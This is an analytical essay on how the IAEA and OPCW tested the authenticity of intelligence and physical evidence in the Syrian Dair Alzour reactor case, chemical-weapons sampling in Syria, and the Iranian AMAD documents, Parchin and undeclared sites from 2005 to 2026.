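Samples from the visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. The steel was compatible with nuclear use but also with other uses. The graphite particles were too small for analysts to tell whether they were pure enough for a reactor. The uranium was therefore the important find. In a letter quoted by the IAEA (2008), Syria claimed that the uranium had been in the Israeli missiles "to increase the destructive power".

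This was a sensible defence because it challenged how much the sample could prove. If missiles of that kind scatter uranium, inspectors would have found particles in the ruins of any building Israel bombed with them. In the earlier example, a sample only twice as likely if the charge is true as if it is false would raise the chance that the charge is true from 43% to 60%, instead of to 94%.

The agency judged from the shape and distribution of the particles that there was a "low probability" of their having come from the munitions. Robert Kelley, who had twice directed the agency's inspection teams in Iraq, thought it had dismissed Syria's explanation too easily. In comments quoted in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*, he accused it of "an appalling lack of technical knowledge about military munitions". Israel could have helped settle the argument by disclosing what its missiles contained,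 but by May 2011 it had given the agency no additional information.

The agency also had evidence that the accusers did not control. Analysts measured the building in commercial satellite pictures from 2001 to 2007 and found its dimensions comparable to those of the gas-cooled reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate* quotes ElBaradei calling it "baffling" that no commercial images were available from just after the raid. Two member states had pictures from that period, in which analysts identified a large central hall, radiation shielding and a pond for spent fuel. The agency eventually obtained its own radar image from the same period, which agreed with the states' pictures as far as its resolution allowed.

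When inspectors checked Syria's answers, they found evidence against them. Syria said that pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. Before the raid, however, the pipes ran from the river to the building and back, and Syria connected them to the plant only afterwards. Its atomic energy organisation had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves the radiation shielding of concrete. Syria said that this was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the organisation had stopped the deliveries after the building was gone. An old pipe to the treatment plant, or a shipping paper that mentioned hospitals, would have made the accusers' story less likely.

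In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency explained in a footnote that absolute proof is not possible and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all available information. It gave no assessment of three other locations that the intelligence had linked to the site, because Syria had not let inspectors visit them. This bears on the charge of laundering, because the agency had intelligence from the same suppliers about all four places and endorsed only the claim it had been able to test. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

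In the same 2011 report, the agency resolved another question largely in Syria's favour. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor, and Syria had changed its explanation more than once. It then let inspectors take samples at a plant in Homs, which it said was the source of the uranium. The agency found the results "not inconsistent" with Syria's account and moved the matter to routine safeguards.

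The agency got beyond "very likely" at Dair Alzour only after Syria's government changed. *Arms Control Today* (2025) reported that the agency sampled the three related locations in 2024 and found processed uranium particles at one of them. After the fall of President Bashar al-Assad that December, the new authorities agreed to open suspected sites. On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the agency about a site that Syria had never declared, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling works consistent with a reactor. Inspectors visited two further locations on 19 August and found nothing nuclear at either, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

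The agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The new government had its own reasons to blame the old one, but 73 tonnes of uranium metal would have been very hard to fake. On 9 September the Board unanimously ended the case (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear*, 2026).

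The accusers were therefore right about the reactor, and so was the agency in its 2011 judgement. Other parts of the charge are harder for inspectors to test. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". In its statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), Britain said it still looked forward to learning where the material had come from. That question bears on the claim that North Korea helped, which inspectors could not have settled by swabbing the building.

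### A graph without a site

In November 2012, the Associated Press published a leaked, supposedly Iranian graph that purported to show the power and energy released over time by a nuclear explosion. It gave inspectors no building to visit, purchase to trace or sample to test, so analysts could only examine its contents and compare them with published science.

The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress did this and found a major mathematical error. They conceded in WMD Junction that a change of units would correct it, but thought such carelessness unlikely in professional scientists working for a national programme. They also objected that the power in the graph peaked after about 130 nanoseconds, when the power of a fission explosion should peak within 30 or 40. They concluded that the graph was either slipshod analysis or "an amateurish hoax".

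David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, disagreed. He argued that the graph might be credible because its curve resembled one in a 1972 paper from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress replied that the two curves differ clearly when plotted on the same time axis. Scott Kemp of MIT saw a likeness to another published graph and suspected that whoever drew the leaked one had copied it from the open literature, according to Common Dreams (2012).

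None of these comparisons can show where the graph came from. An Iranian student and a foreign forger could each have found the same article in a library, copied the curve and got the units wrong. The resemblance and the error are about as likely whichever of them drew the graph, so neither should much change the odds that it was forged. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress accept this point, which weakens their suspicion of a hoax as well as Albright's defence.

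The graph may already have contributed to an official accusation. In November 2011 the IAEA reported information from "two Member States" about computer modelling of a nuclear explosive, allegedly carried out by Iran in 2008 and 2009. A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the leaked graph was among the material behind that passage. The agency attributed the information to the states and called the studies "alleged", so it did not present the finding as its own. But readers of the report could not tell whether the two states relied on separate sources or the same one.

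Butt and Dalnoki-Veress wanted the IAEA to exclude any evidence whose authenticity was in "the slightest doubt" from all its reports and proceedings. That standard would sacrifice useful evidence. At Dair Alzour, it might have kept out the states' photographs, which proved useful once the agency had a radar image to compare them with. A rule like the Yugoslavia tribunal's, which separated leads from evidence, would sacrifice less because analysts could follow up doubtful material but keep it out of a finding until something independent supported it.

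Hibbs thought there was already plenty of evidence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, and noted that Yukiya Amano, then Director General, had judged earlier intelligence on Iran to be authentic. He wrote that the graph could add nothing to that case "because we don't know enough about it". His warning was mainly about the agency, whose technical and political credibility would suffer badly if it failed to vet third-party information rigorously and handle it carefully. One weak document can damage that credibility even when the larger accusation is true, because it gives the accused a reason to dismiss everything else.

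### Chain of custody

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, also has to show that its evidence is authentic. For samples, this means keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held a sample from its collection until a laboratory analyses it. Without that record, chemists can identify what is in a sample but cannot tell where it came from.

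In April 2018, for example, an OPCW team went to the Syrian town of Douma two weeks after an alleged chemical attack and collected samples itself. The samples were to go first to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands and then to other laboratories it had approved, according to a statement in Diplomat Magazine (2018). A government could still tell such a team where to look. But if the government handed over a vial of its own, the team would have no record of the collection and would have to take the government's word for where and when it happened.

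Custody is also hard to keep when the accused state holds the evidence. OPCW investigators wanted to take the gas cylinders from Douma to their headquarters, but Syria would not let them leave the country. The cylinders were put in sealed containers, and the OPCW told Syria not to open or move them without its written consent. Syria later reported that Israeli bombing had destroyed them at a site about 60 kilometres from where they should have been (Al-Bab, 2021). If so, the OPCW can no longer check the seals for tampering.

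The record also can't cover anything that happened before the inspectors arrived. Since Assad's fall, Russia has argued that his opponents could falsify evidence for revenge and that nobody can now establish a proper chain of custody for new samples in Syria, according to Jusoor's *Russia Sabotages Chemical Weapons Inspections in Syria*. The argument suits Russia, which was Assad's ally, but a sample taken years later from a place that has changed hands does prove less than one taken the same week.

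The treaty offers a stronger way to test an accusation while the evidence is fresh. A member state can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects a suspected site in another member state. When the OPCW published *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, it had practised these inspections in exercises but never carried one out.

Intelligence documents are harder to trace because the supplying government wants to hide the early links in the chain of custody, namely the agent who copied the paper and the officer who received it. In the Niger case, the agency made up for the missing links by finding genuine letters elsewhere. For the 2012 graph, nobody outside the supplying government could say who had held it before the leak.

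Inspectors avoid this difficulty when they find the papers themselves. After Assad fell, the OPCW received information linking more than 100 sites, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, to his government's chemical weapons work. Its teams set out to visit them all. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reported that they had so far visited 19 locations and collected six samples and over 6,000 documents. To deceive them with a forgery, someone would have had to plant it in Syria before they arrived, and the inspectors would still need to check its contents against the rest of the collection.

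## The AMAD documents and the IAEA's reports of 2011 and 2015

The documents at the centre of the Iranian case describe work that people under Iran's defence ministry allegedly did in 2002 and 2003. They run to more than a thousand pages and include letters, technical reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. According to the IAEA, the work was part of the AMAD Plan, a programme run by an official named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The agency called the documents the "alleged studies documentation", which let it discuss them without deciding whether they were real.

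The papers cover three kinds of work. The first is a process for making "green salt", a uranium compound that can be turned into metal or into material for enrichment. The second is the testing of high explosives and fast detonators. The third, Project 111, is the redesign of the Shahab-3, an Iranian missile, so that its nose can hold a new spherical payload. A country might do any one of these things without wanting a bomb, so the accusation depends heavily on the papers that connect them.

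How the papers left Iran is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) gives a version the institute heard from intelligence officials. In their account, German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who passed electronic files to his wife shortly before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and handed them to American authorities. The officials assumed he was dead. If the story is true, the United States had strong reasons to hide details that would have helped others judge the files, but the officials who told it also wanted people to believe the files.

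### The briefings of 2005 and 2008

In July 2005 Robert Joseph, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the documents to senior IAEA officials in Vienna. He emphasized the missile drawings, according to the journalist Gareth Porter, who has argued that the documents are forgeries.

The agency and Iran spent much of the next two years on other disputes. In August 2007 they agreed on a work plan, and by February 2008 the agency considered six older issues settled or no longer outstanding, which left the alleged studies as the main issue. That month Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, showed some of the documents to member states at a closed technical briefing. He told them the information was consistent only with weapons development, according to *Western Nations Push IAEA to Disclose* (2009), a news summary reposted on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire.

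Heinonen's staff and experts from countries that had not supplied the information had compared the details in the papers with six possible payloads: nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional explosive warheads, a device to produce an electromagnetic pulse, and a satellite. The details included several detonators, a burst below 3,000 feet and a test sketch with a shaft 400 metres deep. The team ruled out every payload except a nuclear one. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that if the information were true, it would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. This settled most of the argument about what the missile papers meant, but not whether they were genuine.

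Between February and May the agency also showed Iran material from the collection. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, which confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the allegations forged. It dismissed the papers on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records Iran's complaint that it had seen electronic versions but had not received the copies it needed to prove they were forged. ElBaradei explained in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies.

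The agency then suggested ways round this. It asked Iran to mark which parts of the documents were true and which were fabricated, and to produce the originals of some letters whose existence Iran had acknowledged. It also asked to meet people named in the documents and visit three workshops, and offered to discuss how Iran could protect its conventional military secrets. By September 2008 Iran had provided none of this. The agency reported that it had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged studies.

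### ElBaradei's refusal and Amano's decision

The Secretariat was divided over the documents. Experts in the safeguards department wrote an internal assessment, one version of which ran to 67 pages. In the excerpts that Albright's institute published, they judged that Iran had "sufficient information to be able to design and produce a workable implosion nuclear device". But Albright said in a 2008 interview, quoted by Porter, that ElBaradei's office considered the documents forgeries. Albright did not work there, but he believed the documents were genuine and had no obvious reason to invent the office's doubts.

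In August 2009 the United States and other Western governments pressed ElBaradei to publish more. *Agency*, an Associated Press story in the Lawrence Journal-World, reported that American, French and Israeli officials accused him of withholding a "secret annex". ElBaradei called such allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless" in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. He listed the authenticity of the information among the "most difficult and important questions" still open.

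After the Associated Press quoted the internal assessment that September, the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* repeated that the agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present weapons programme. The agency said it had already given the Board everything its experts had finished vetting. In another statement, it explained that a report goes through several drafts and needs the agreement of all the relevant staff and the Director General. The leaked text was therefore the view of some experts and not yet a finding of the agency.

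ElBaradei had good reason to be careful, because six years earlier his staff had exposed the Niger papers as forgeries, and those had also reached them through the United States. Despite his refusal, people with access to the assessment leaked its conclusions to journalists. The public read the strongest sentences without an official account of which state had supplied which information.

Yukiya Amano succeeded Mohamed ElBaradei as the IAEA's director general at the end of 2009, and the agency's language soon changed. In May 2008 it had written that the information "appears to be generally consistent". In February 2010 it called the material "broadly consistent and credible". In September 2011 Amano told the Board that he hoped to explain the basis of the agency's concerns in more detail, and on 8 November he did so in a long annex to his regular report on Iran.

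Critics attributed the change to politics, and some cited a leaked American cable about Amano, but the evidence had also grown. In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran a connection between the green salt work and the missile work. Its staff were later shown documents that connected the two, and other governments supplied more information. The two directors also seem to have applied different standards, so the same evidence could lead them to different conclusions. ElBaradei spoke of "concrete proof", which the agency did not have, while Amano asked whether the information was credible as a whole.

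### How the annex argues

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2011/65, 2011) attributes the alleged studies documentation to a single member state. More than ten member states had supplied other material, such as procurement details, financial records and information about the foreign travel of people said to be involved. In 2008, the agency had described the documents shown to Iran as coming from several states. That description may have covered papers from other states, but it made the alleged studies documentation sound more widely sourced than the 2011 report does.

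The agency also gathered substantial evidence of its own. Its staff searched scientific journals, bought satellite images and used what they had learned on inspections. In 2007 they interviewed a member of the clandestine network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology, who told them that Iran had also received design information for a nuclear explosive. They also met a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran, and they confirmed by three separate routes that he had been there from about 1996 to about 2002.

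In the annex the agency gives its reasons for judging the information "overall, credible". The alleged studies documentation was too large and complex to be a likely forgery, and it included the routine letters of a working organisation. Information from other states, from interviews and from the agency's own research matched it on people, dates and technical content. Iran had confirmed some details, given incomplete or contradictory answers about others, and repeatedly admitted to hidden facilities only after someone else had found them.

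Some of these reasons are better than others. Iran's well-documented record of concealment made a further secret more likely, but it did not show that any particular page was authentic. The agency described its sources as independent, but the annex does not name them, so a reader cannot rule out that several governments shared one source. Staff had also questioned the supplying state about its underlying sources and its forensic tests on the documents. This was sensible, but the same state had made the accusation and run the tests.

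The word "overall" describes the body of information as a whole, so it doesn't mean that every item in the annex is equally well supported. Readers have to judge individual items from the agency's wording, which is fairly consistent.

| Wording | Example in the annex | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| "a Member State" | Work on a neutron initiator after 2004 | One government made the claim |
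| "two Member States" | Computer modelling in 2008 and 2009 | Two governments made it, possibly from one source |
| "Member States" | The order to halt the AMAD Plan in late 2003 | More than one government made it |
| "has been able to verify" or "confirm" | The foreign expert's stay in Iran | Agency staff checked it themselves |
| "in the Agency's view" | The missile papers are unlikely to be forged | Agency experts made a judgement |

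A neutron initiator, a small component at the centre of a bomb, releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. One state told the agency that Iran had worked on capsules suitable for such a device. Another said that Iran might also have tested how well the capsules produced neutrons. The claim about later years was weaker. A single state said that work "may have continued" after 2004 and that Iran had begun a four-year programme to validate the design from about 2006. The agency added that the capsule matched design information that the smuggling network had allegedly given Iran. The match gave some support to the earlier claims but did not show that anyone was still working on the device in 2006.

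Two states alleged that Iran had modelled how the core of a bomb would behave when explosives compressed it, and had calculated how large the explosion would be. Agency staff had seen the models and the results, but seeing a calculation does not establish who did it, as the graph leaked in 2012 showed. Staff had also found published papers by Iranian university researchers on related physics, but acknowledged that such studies were common in reactor research and conventional weapons work.

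The annex is therefore candid about its sources if read closely. It even states that the IAEA understood events after 2003 less well because it had less information. The main report is less careful. Its summary states that the information "indicates" that Iran carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive and that some "may still be ongoing", but does not give the number of states that supplied the later claims. Most people were likely to read the findings in this summary or in a headline such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*.

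### What governments did with the report

Board members received the report and quickly leaked it. Slavin (2011), writing for the news agency IPS the day it came out, noted that the later evidence was thin: the initiator claim came from one state and the information on modelling from two. She described a restrained response from the Obama administration, which suggested it would use the findings to press for a diplomatic solution and stricter enforcement of existing sanctions. Conservative groups wanted sanctions on Iran's central bank and a readiness to use force.

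People who had followed the case disagreed about how much of the report was new. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it added new details to what was already known. Albright was reassured by the finding that the structured programme had stopped in 2003, which suggested to him that "pressure worked". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the report "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated".

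In a resolution on 18 November 2011, the Board expressed "deep and increasing concern" and called on Iran to give access to all relevant sites, documents and people, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The Board did not need to send the case to the Security Council because it had already done so in 2006. The resolution gave the agency a stronger mandate to ask questions, but Iran gave few answers. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement.

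Iran began to cooperate more in November 2013, when it was also negotiating with the United States and other powers over its nuclear programme. Iran and the agency agreed on 18 practical measures, but only three concerned the alleged weapons work, and Iran had completed just one of those by July 2015. The nuclear deal reached that month required Iran to finish answering the agency's questions before the deal took effect. Iran now had to answer to get sanctions relief, an incentive the annex alone had not provided.

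### The dispute over authenticity

Porter concluded that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic" and that Israel had fabricated them. His best argument is that the drawings show an outdated missile nose. They show the "dunce cap" of the original Shahab-3, which Iran had bought from North Korea, but the new missile Iran tested in August 2004 had a nose shaped more like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, an expert on Iranian missiles, estimated that engineers had introduced the changes two to five years before the test. The redesign papers begin in 2003, so if they are genuine, the engineers were apparently fitting a secret warhead into a nose that the military had already decided to replace. A foreign forger who knew nothing of the new missile before the test would have drawn the old one.

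Heinonen confirmed the shape and offered Porter two explanations: the group worked for Fakhrizadeh, not the missile programme, and it might have received its orders before the change. Porter answered the first by citing a letter in the collection, dated March 2003, in which Fakhrizadeh asked a company in the missile programme for data. He answered the second with Elleman's dates.

This is a real anomaly, but it proves less than Porter thinks. The letter shows that the group wanted data, not that the missile makers told it about their next model. Large secret programmes often keep teams from knowing about each other's work. Iran also declared the older missile operational in July 2003, so engineers might have kept planning for the weapon their country actually had. The wrong nose should make readers somewhat more suspicious of a forgery, but far from certain of one.

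Porter's objection to the green salt papers has held up better. Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation had already chosen a conversion process and had been building a plant for it since 1999, so a second design from a small company called Kimia Maadan made little sense. The design was also poor. Iranian officials spotted mistakes in it even though they could not keep the papers, and Heinonen admitted to "technical inconsistencies" at the February 2008 briefing. American analysts guessed that the process was a fallback in case someone bombed the main plant, or an idea that Iran had dropped. In 2015 the IAEA judged the design "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran already had. It attributed the flaws to bad engineering, but a forger with a weak grasp of chemistry could have made the same mistakes.

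Iran complained that it was not given copies of the documents. It found a real error after a brief look at one flow sheet, which suggests that it might have found others if it had been able to study the whole collection. By withholding copies, the supplier denied the agency one of the better tests of the documents, since few people are as motivated to find a mistake as the accused. Soltanieh went further in a letter reported in The Financial Express' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, arguing that the United States had never handed over original documents and that the matter was closed. But Iran did not need copies to let inspectors visit the workshops or question the people named in the papers.

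A letter to Kimia Maadan shows how a partly genuine document can mislead either side. An engineering firm wrote it in May 2003 about the delivery of an industrial control system. The copy from the United States had handwritten notes, including a reference to the leaders of the missile project. In January 2008, Iran presented the original, which had no notes. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), Soltanieh recalled that the agency's team had accepted the original as authentic.

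Porter inferred that a forger had obtained a routine letter from the firm and written the incriminating words on it. The agency argued in August 2009 that the original letter demonstrated a "direct link" to the alleged studies. The original proves that whoever assembled the collection had a real Iranian letter, but the accusation rests on the notes. Neither inference is safe, because an Iranian official could have written the notes on a photocopy for colleagues, leaving the original clean, just as easily as a forger could have added them abroad. Handwriting samples from the people named in the papers would have been more useful than the letter.

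The agency and Albright's institute relied mainly on the size of the collection as evidence that it was genuine. An intelligence official told the institute that it would be extremely difficult to fake so much experimental data. This argument is persuasive for most of the papers, but less so for the few pages that connect the projects, because a forger could insert a handful of false letters into a thousand pages of genuine engineering documents. Porter most wanted to see those connecting pages authenticated.

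In 2008 Albright said that people who had read the documents did not know what to make of them, and he asked why they covered only three projects when a bomb needs many more. The annex partly filled this gap with information from other states about procurement, metal components, initiators and preparations for a test. American intelligence had also concluded in 2007, partly from intercepted conversations among Iranian officials, that Iran had stopped weapons work in 2003. The intercepts came from the same government as the documents but from a different source. Porter replied that the officials might have been discussing a policy decision rather than a programme under way.

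Heinonen told Porter that he had never claimed the documents were genuine. He and the agency argued that the documents were detailed and consistent enough that Iran should answer them. Porter objected that this reversed the burden of proof. His objection has merit where Iran had to disprove a document it could not keep, but it is weaker where Iran had admitted the activity. For example, Iran acknowledged developing fast detonators, so the agency could fairly ask what they were for.

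### Parchin

Inspectors could check for themselves at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Several states told the agency that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 to contain test explosions. These experiments, called hydrodynamic tests, use ordinary explosives to squeeze a dummy bomb core so that engineers can see whether it compresses evenly. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 after an earlier tip, but they had used satellite pictures to choose which areas to see, and none included the building said to house the chamber.

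For the 2011 report, the agency found commercial images consistent with the states' account. It confirmed when the cylinder was built and some of its dimensions from independent evidence, including a publication by the foreign explosives expert. The cylinder could contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough for the alleged tests.

In February 2012 the agency asked to visit. Commercial satellite images then appeared to show Iran covering the building, replacing its outer walls and part of its roof, and demolishing five structures nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and machines scraped the ground over a wide area. Inspectors did not get samples until September 2015.

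On 20 September, Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building. They found no chamber but saw signs of recent refurbishment, an oddly shaped floor and an incomplete ventilation system. The agency reported that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had maintained the chain of custody.

Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the laboratory found no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage. It did find two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, but judged these too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In October Iran produced an aerial photograph to challenge the agency's pictures. New images that the agency obtained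 from several sources supported the presence of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000.

The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation, and that Iran's building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. It did not conclude that Iran had tested bomb components at Parchin. The absence of explosive residue counts against Iran's claim that the building had always been a chemical store, but only weakly, because a thorough renovation could have removed traces of stored chemicals as well as traces of tests. The images are better evidence, though they establish only that there was a cylinder, not what anyone did inside it.

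### The final assessment

The 2015 report, GOV/2015/68, covered all 12 areas of the 2011 annex again. The agency assessed that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 "as a coordinated effort". It also assessed that some activities took place later, but outside any coordinated effort, and that the work did not advance "beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The agency had "no credible indications" of relevant activity after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material connected with the weapons work.

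The IAEA's 2015 report was milder than the leaked draft of 2009, which stated that Iran "may still be conducting a comprehensive programme". It also withdrew the 2011 report's suggestion that some work might be continuing. In four of the 12 areas, the agency had received no new information since 2011 apart from what it saw at two workshops, so those parts of the report still relied largely on the old documents.

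Under the working test for laundering, the main claims fare differently, mostly because the agency checked some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Check by the agency | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign explosives expert worked in Iran | Interviewed him and used two other routes; Iran later confirmed his presence | Not laundered |
| Iran had a coordinated structure before the end of 2003 | Put the details to Iran, which confirmed many of them | Not laundered, though the purpose is an inference |
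| Workshops made parts for Project 111 | Visited two of the three workshops | The places passed; the work remains untested |
| Iran installed a test chamber at Parchin | Satellite images, a technical publication and a visit | The cylinder passed; the tests remain unproven |
| AMAD had kilograms of uranium metal | Re-examined Iran's material accounts | Tested and not confirmed |
| Iran worked on an initiator after 2004 | No decisive check described | Untested, but attributed to one state |
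| Iran modelled a bomb between 2005 and 2009 | Compared the material with Iranian publications | The nearest to laundering |

The finding about a coordinated structure was based partly on Iran's own statements. In 2015 Iran confirmed a significant proportion of the agency's information about the organisations involved, but denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of a weapons programme. The agency could therefore say with some confidence that an organisation "suitable" for coordinating such work was in place. It still had to rely on the documents and on other governments to conclude that there had been a coordinated effort.

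At the two workshops, inspectors found buildings and equipment that matched the descriptions in the alleged studies. The visits made the documents more credible by showing that the workshops were not invented. They did not authenticate the missile work, because a forger who knew of the workshops could have written a false story around them.

The agency investigated a claim from its intelligence suppliers that the AMAD Plan had uranium metal available, and could not confirm it. In 2011 inspectors at a Tehran laboratory had measured 19.8 kilograms less material than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, which seemed to fit the claim. When the agency reexamined the difference in 2014, it found that it was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements. The agency also visited the Gchine mine, a suspected secret source of uranium, and concluded that the mine could not have produced a substantial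 amount before 2006. It did not rule out that AMAD had a small quantity of metal, but Iran's accounts could be explained without it.

The IAEA had also decided before the 2015 talks that one indicator that Iran had made initiators was "weaker than previously considered". Iran denied any work on initiators driven by explosive shock and showed inspectors a research institute that generated neutrons by another method. Inspectors couldn't tell from that visit whether a different group had worked on bomb components elsewhere. The agency drew no separate conclusion about the initiator, and it still attributed the claim about later years to one member state. A reader of the report itself would not mistake that claim for something inspectors had found, so the case falls short of laundering, even though nobody tested the claim properly.

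In 2011, the IAEA attributed the allegation about modelling to two states. In 2015, it made its own assessment that Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It added that the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Between the two reports, the agency had received more information from member states. Iran had attributed the relevant published papers to the work of one researcher and shown the agency his doctoral thesis. Agency staff noticed that the papers shared some wording, dimensions and other parameters with the material from the states.

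As with the leaked graph, these similarities fit both an Iranian author and a forger who borrowed from published work. The comparison could have exposed a forger whose work resembled nothing published in Iran, but it was unlikely to expose one who had read the papers first. The agency may have run other checks that it did not describe, but judging by its published reasoning, it endorsed a claim that it had tested only weakly.

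Iran admitted developing the detonators but disputed their purpose, so the claim about them was not a case of laundering. In 2014 it said it had developed them to prevent accidents with conventional explosives, and gave the agency a list of five accidents, which turned out to be unrelated to the programme or from the wrong period. A second list of six was better, though at least one of those accidents did not seem to involve a detonator. The agency also became more cautious. In 2011 it had written that such detonators had few non-nuclear uses, but in 2015 it acknowledged their growing civilian and conventional military use.

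On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted a resolution that closed the investigation. Amano told members his assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. An American spokesman said the assessment was consistent with what the United States had long believed. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, rejected some of the findings and maintained that the studies had always served civilian or conventional military purposes. In January 2016 Iran circulated its reply through the IAEA's *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

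The nuclear deal could not take effect until the Board closed the matter, so Board members had a strong reason not to insist on fuller answers. They closed it even though Iran had not explained Parchin or accepted that the AMAD Plan was a weapons programme. The agency could not get the original documents until Israel seized an Iranian archive in 2018.

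## Iran from the seized archive to the Security Council referral of 2026

In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly presented an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA had closed its investigation of Iran's alleged weapons work less than three years earlier. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the agency now holds the whole archive. The answers to its new questions were easier to check than the answers to many of the old ones because the new questions concerned nuclear material at particular places.

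### Four undeclared locations

From 2019, the agency investigated four places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran denies that it cleared any of them to hide evidence. The dates below come from Albright and colleagues.

| Location | What the agency believes Iran did there | Site cleared | First access | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Stored equipment and nuclear material | 2018–19 | 2019 | Man-made uranium particles |
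| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium | 2004 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for a weapon | 2019–21 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | Made neutron initiators | 2003–04 | 2004 | None possible |

Netanyahu named Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, in a speech at the United Nations in September 2018. The agency could confirm for itself that containers had stood there, because it could see them coming and going in satellite pictures from 2010 to 2018. Inspectors took samples in 2019, and the laboratory found particles of uranium that people had processed, unlike the traces in ordinary soil.

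Iran gave its fullest answers in a note of June 2025, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with stores of detergents, food, fabrics, tyres and scrap. It said a tenant had altered the ground slightly at the landlord's request before handing the property back. The agency believed the containers had been driven away intact, but Iran said workers had cut them up on the spot. Iran said it could find no innocent source for the uranium and concluded that saboteurs had probably put it there.

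Sabotage is conceivable, since the Israeli agents who removed an archive from a Tehran warehouse could presumably also have planted uranium particles. But the agency said that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as particles at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory (JHL), a declared nuclear laboratory in Tehran. A saboteur would therefore have needed uranium with that signature. Iran replied that it had never received information about this match, and offered to send more details of a sabotage network. It had shown some of its evidence to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May 2025, but the agency considered it insufficient.

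Documents led the agency to Varamin. Iran said they had been fabricated by "an ill-intended entity", plainly meaning Israel. Inspectors got in about 16 years after the site was cleared and still found uranium. Iran said the site had extracted sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until this became uneconomic in 2004. The agency found no trace of it. Iran replied, reasonably, that this did not prove there had never been any. But extracting sodium sulphate could not account for the uranium, so here too Iran suggested sabotage.

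The agency had photographs from a third party, which Iran identified as Israel, of what appeared to be neutron-detection equipment at Marivan. It first asked for access to the site in 2019 and got it in August 2020. In the meantime, buildings in the site's support area were torn down, which Iran blamed on scavengers looking for scrap iron. Iran said that the explosions at the site had been controlled disposal of old munitions, and that the uranium found there came from a mine and a chemical laboratory that another country had operated. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency called this account of the uranium "possible" and said in May 2023 that it had no further questions. It did not withdraw its assessment that Iran had tested protective shielding there in preparation for using neutron detectors.

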